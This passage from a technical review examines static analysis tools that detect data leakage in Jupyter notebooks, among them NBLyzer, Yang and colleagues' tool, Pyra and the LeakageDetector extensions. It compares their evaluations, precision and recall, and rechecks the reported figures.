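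Urban and colleagues reply that data science code is relatively simple. Only about ten of the 2,111 notebooks in their evaluation (0.5 percent) assigned data frames in a way that required an alias analysis, and none used dynamic code evaluation. But leaks were also rare, affecting at most 16 notebooks. The figures come only from competition notebooks and may not apply to larger programs.

### What changed from the 2022 analysis

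NBLyzer's existing leakage analysis detected taint but could not track parts of a data frame separately, so it would have missed the heart.csv leak, in which training and testing share a single row. Subotić and colleagues sketched an extension for overlap leakage in a 2022 paper but did not prove it sound. Urban and colleagues found "a number of soundness issues" in that paper while working on their own formal version, but they do not list the issues.

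The earlier approach renamed or reset the recorded sources as data passed through the program, but the new one always traces data back to the original input. Resetting can hide a leak. If a rescaled table counted as a new source, a program could train on it and test on the original table, and the two would seem unrelated.

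## What the evaluations found and how rival tools compare

The soundness proof does not show how many leaks the tool finds in real notebooks or how often it raises false alarms. Urban and colleagues tested it on notebooks from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions.

### The 2025 evaluation

Urban and colleagues started with 2,413 notebooks from four competitions. The tool could not process 302, for reasons such as syntax errors. The remaining 2,111 have an average of 24 cells, with about nine lines of code per cell. The tool analysed 7,378 possible executions, each beginning with a cell that needs no variables from other cells. Four data scientists at Microsoft then judged whether each alarm was real.

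| Analysis | Real taint leaks | Real overlap leaks | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBLyzer's older analysis | 10 | 0 | 2 | 83% |
| New analysis | 10 | 15 | 2 | 93% |

The table counts executions rather than notebooks. The taint leaks occurred in 5 notebooks and the overlap leaks in 11. Both analyses found the same taint leaks and raised two false alarms, so the whole improvement comes from detecting overlap.

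The team wanted the tool to respond within one second so that it could run while somebody edits a notebook. It did so for over 99 percent of the notebooks. The slow ones had many cells that share data. For example, one used the same training data in 27 of its 50 cells. The new analysis was 7 percent slower than the old one.

The team's 2022 preprint gives different counts: 2,088 notebooks, 30 real leaks and 2 false alarms, for a precision of 94 percent. The 2025 article does not explain the change. One difference is that the 2025 evaluation stopped searching after five cells, while 12 of the 30 leaks in the preprint took six or eight cells to appear. The later evaluation could not have found those 12 unless a shorter sequence of cells also leads to them.

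### Checking the headline figures

Urban and colleagues' analysis detected 25 leaks and the older analysis detected 10, an increase of 150 percent. They report the increase as 60 percent, but that is the share of the 25 leaks that the older analysis missed.

They also report a "bug rate" of 1.2 percent, which is the 25 leaking executions divided by the 2,111 notebooks. But at most 16 notebooks leaked, or 0.8 percent. Counting by notebook also lowers the precision slightly. If no notebook had more than one kind of alarm, it is 89 percent, because 16 of the 18 notebooks with alarms had real leaks.

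The team did not measure recall, which would require looking for leaks that the tool missed. They say in the preprint that inspecting all the notebooks by hand is infeasible, but inspecting a random sample would have given an estimate.

Some of the overlap leaks are also hypothetical, because they occur only if the user skips the cell that splits the data. The article does not say how many of the 15 are hypothetical. Users often run cells out of order. Siddik, Li and Bezemer (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook*, cite a finding that about 36 percent of notebooks on GitHub were not run in linear order. But this doesn't show that anyone skipped these particular cells. Jupyter numbers each cell by when it was last run, so the team could have looked for signs of skipped cells in notebooks that had kept these numbers.

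### Two false alarms

Both false alarms arose because different objects can have functions with the same name. In scikit-learn, for example, a StandardScaler uses `fit_transform` to rescale columns, which mixes information from all rows. A LabelEncoder uses it to replace categories with numbers, which is harmless according to the article. The analysis does not track object types, so it has to assume that every `fit_transform` causes taint.

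By the team's own definition, however, a LabelEncoder can cause a leak. It numbers the categories in alphabetical order, so "cat" and "dog" become 0 and 1. If one test row changes from "dog" to "cow", every remaining "dog" becomes 2, including those in the training data. A test row can therefore affect the training data, which violates independence. The new numbers carry almost no useful information about the test rows, so it is reasonable to call such an alarm false, but the evaluation then measures precision by a more practical standard than the definition used in the proof.

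### The rival analysis by Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues published the main rival tool in 2022. It follows data through a notebook's code and labels each operation by how it treats rows. Some operations handle each row separately, such as filling gaps with a fixed value. Others combine rows, such as computing a mean, or duplicate them. It also works out which data each model was trained and tested on. It reports taint leakage, which Yang and colleagues call preprocessing leakage, if the training data contains the result of an operation that combined rows, including test rows.

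Yang and colleagues use rules of thumb and do not aim for soundness. Their tool does not track row numbers and normally treats two parts of the same table as separate. It would therefore miss the leak in the heart.csv notebook, where one row is in both the training and the test data. Yang and colleagues accept this because they consider such mistakes "very rare". However, their tool recognizes library functions that create extra rows for a rare class, and treats any later split of that table as unsafe.

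To measure accuracy, one of the researchers labelled 100 random notebooks from GitHub by hand. Where the labels and the tool disagreed, a second researcher helped to decide which was right, and they corrected the labels of seven notebooks. The tool could analyse 94 of the notebooks. It reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real, and missed 19 others, for a precision of 97.6 percent and a recall of 67.8 percent. The true recall may be lower, because nobody rechecked the notebooks where the labels and the tool agreed, so any leak that both missed was not counted.

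At least 12 of the 19 missed leaks were repeated-test leakage, which Urban's team does not address. For taint and overlap leakage together, the published counts imply a recall of 75 to 81 percent.

Yang and colleagues then ran the tool on 107,603 GitHub notebooks that use common machine learning libraries, and it reported at least one kind of leakage in 29.6 percent of them. The rate was 33.0 percent for course assignments and 16.2 percent for tutorials, which other people may copy. The researchers also ran the tool on 670 notebooks from two Kaggle competitions, one on Titanic survival and one on house prices, where it reported taint leakage in about 56 percent.

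### Pyra, a later tool from Urban and others

Urban is also a co-author of a newer tool that checks for leakage. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026), in *Pyra*, present a linter, a program that warns about questionable code. It has 16 kinds of warning for data science, including unsuitable charts and random splits that nobody could reproduce. Pyra gives each variable a descriptive type, such as "standardized column", and uses these types to look for two signs of leakage:

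- The code splits data that it has already scaled or used for selecting features.
- The code calls `fit` or `fit_transform` on test data after a split.

Under the second rule, Pyra would warn about a scikit-learn version of program Q, the 2025 article's example of a leak-free program, because Q fits a second scaler to the test rows. Pyra would accept the standard practice of fitting the scaler to the training rows and applying it to both halves, even though this violates independence. In this respect it is closer to the one-way definition that Yang and colleagues use. Pyra does not track row numbers, so it would miss the overlap in the heart.csv notebook. It also assumes that users run the cells from top to bottom.

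Dolcetti and colleagues collected 9,259 Kaggle notebooks and kept 4,375, excluding very short ones and any that define their own functions or classes. Pyra could analyse 2,286 of these and raised 141 leakage warnings. The researchers checked 100 of the analysed notebooks by hand and found 16 leaks. Pyra had found 10 of them, a recall of 62.5 percent, and had raised two false alarms. A stricter mode, which shows only higher-confidence warnings, found the same 10 leaks without false alarms. The missed leaks included scaling written as arithmetic instead of a library call.

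The paper is inconsistent about the false alarms. In a comparison with another linter, MLScent, it counts leakage warnings in 12 notebooks and calls them all correct, but the detailed results list two as false. MLScent raised no leakage warnings in any of the 12.

### How common leakage is

The two main surveys disagree widely about how many notebooks have leaks.

| Survey | Notebooks | Taint leakage | Overlap leakage |
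|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and colleagues, Kaggle | 2,111 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, GitHub | 107,603 | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, Kaggle | 670 | 56% | Not measured |

Running both tools on the same notebooks would help explain the gap, but neither team did. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that NBLyzer's leakage analysis was not publicly available. The 2025 article links to NBLyzer's public code but does not mention the rival tool.

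Leakage was much more common in Yang and colleagues' Kaggle notebooks than on GitHub, partly because of the two competitions they chose. Both require a lot of data preparation, and in both, Kaggle provides the test rows without labels. Competitors often join these rows to the training rows before preparing the data, which may improve their scores. This does not explain why Urban's team found so little leakage, since their notebooks also came from Kaggle competitions. Under the team's printed rules, joining the two files and then rescaling the result counts as a leak.

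Differences in how leakage is defined explain little of the gap in the table, because the table leaves out repeated-test leakage, the most common kind in the GitHub survey at 18.5 percent.

The tool's running times are better evidence that Urban's team missed many leaks. In the 2022 preprint, with a limit of four cells, the analysis took 0.003 seconds on average, but 0.07 seconds when the tool moved on to a second cell, so it did this in at most about 400 of 7,391 executions. In at least roughly four fifths of the notebooks, it therefore never combined two cells and could find a leak only if a single cell contained every step from reading the file to testing the model. The 2025 evaluation used a similar number of executions and a limit of five cells, so it probably had the same weakness.

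One likely cause is the condition for moving between cells, which never lets the tool go on to a cell that only reads a second file.

The hand-checked sample for Pyra also suggests that leaks are more common than the 2025 evaluation found. At least 10 of those 100 Kaggle notebooks had one, compared with at most 0.8 percent in that evaluation. The samples differ, and Dolcetti and colleagues also counted some mistakes with time series, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

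Two other explanations are plausible but untested. Yang and colleagues searched the documentation of five libraries for relevant functions, while NBLyzer's list covers only the most common functions of two libraries. Yang and colleagues also excluded notebooks that don't use a machine learning library, whereas the 2,111 notebooks may include some that never train a model.

The 0.8 percent figure is therefore best read as a minimum. The 56 percent figure is also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues did not check their Kaggle results by hand. Their GitHub figure has better support, since they found taint leakage in 20 of the 100 notebooks they labelled. But when they experimented with some of the notebooks, they often found little or no difference in accuracy.

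The teams agree more closely about splits that overlap by mistake, as in the heart.csv notebook. Urban's team found overlap leakage in only 11 notebooks, some of which leak only if the user skips a cell. Such splits seem rare, as Yang and colleagues assumed. The higher rate of overlap on GitHub comes from other mistakes, such as training a model on the whole table and testing it on part of that table.

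### Repairing leaks

Subotić also worked on repairing leaks automatically, in *Program Repair Guided by Datalog-Defined Static Analysis* (Liu, Mechtaev and colleagues, 2023). The tool represents a program as a list of facts, such as which step follows which. It replaces some of these facts with unknowns and works out which values would stop the analysis from reporting a leak. It then looks for the smallest such change. Urban and colleagues describe this work as based on Subotić's 2022 leakage analysis, but the repair paper says it uses Yang and colleagues' rules.

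The tool correctly repaired 6 of 11 taint leaks, while two rival repair tools repaired none. According to Liu and colleagues' slides, the tool produced plausible but incorrect repairs for another four, so a developer would still have to check each repair, even if the leakage warning disappears.

In *Static Analysis of Data Transformations in Jupyter Notebooks* (2023), Negrini, Shabadi and Urban turn a notebook into a graph of the operations it performs on data frames. This graph could make future analyses easier to build. Unlike the 2025 leakage tool, it can handle two variables that refer to the same data frame. The researchers mention leakage detection as a possible use, but the application they develop works out which columns an input file must have.

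### Use outside research

Yang and colleagues' tool has come closest to everyday use, through two extensions for code editors. In *LeakageDetector*, AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues (2025) add it to PyCharm, a Python editor. The extension highlights leaks and outlines changes that the user has to complete. For repeated-test leakage, it renames the test data and leaves a note to load new data, but the leak remains if the user doesn't do so.

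*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for notebooks in Visual Studio Code. It offers more complete repairs and lets users ask an AI assistant for a repair. Two of the paper's three printed examples of repaired code contain new errors. One splits a table before creating it. The other prepares new test data correctly but tests the model on the unprepared version.

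Both teams relied on Yang and colleagues' figures for detection accuracy instead of measuring the accuracy of their own extensions. Eight people from Stevens Institute of Technology tried the first extension, and three students there tried the second. They were mostly satisfied, but such small tests do not show whether working data scientists would use the extensions or produce fewer leaks with them.

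There is little evidence that data scientists use NBLyzer's leakage analysis in their work. The 2022 preprint mentions experience with users, who typically wanted warnings 4 to 10 cells ahead, but does not give the number of users.

Dolcetti and colleagues expect tools like Pyra to become more useful as data analysts rely on AI to write their code. They suggest analysts could check the generated code with Pyra, then repair it themselves or with a language model's help. Their evaluation did not test this, since it used notebooks from Kaggle and did not examine AI-written code separately.
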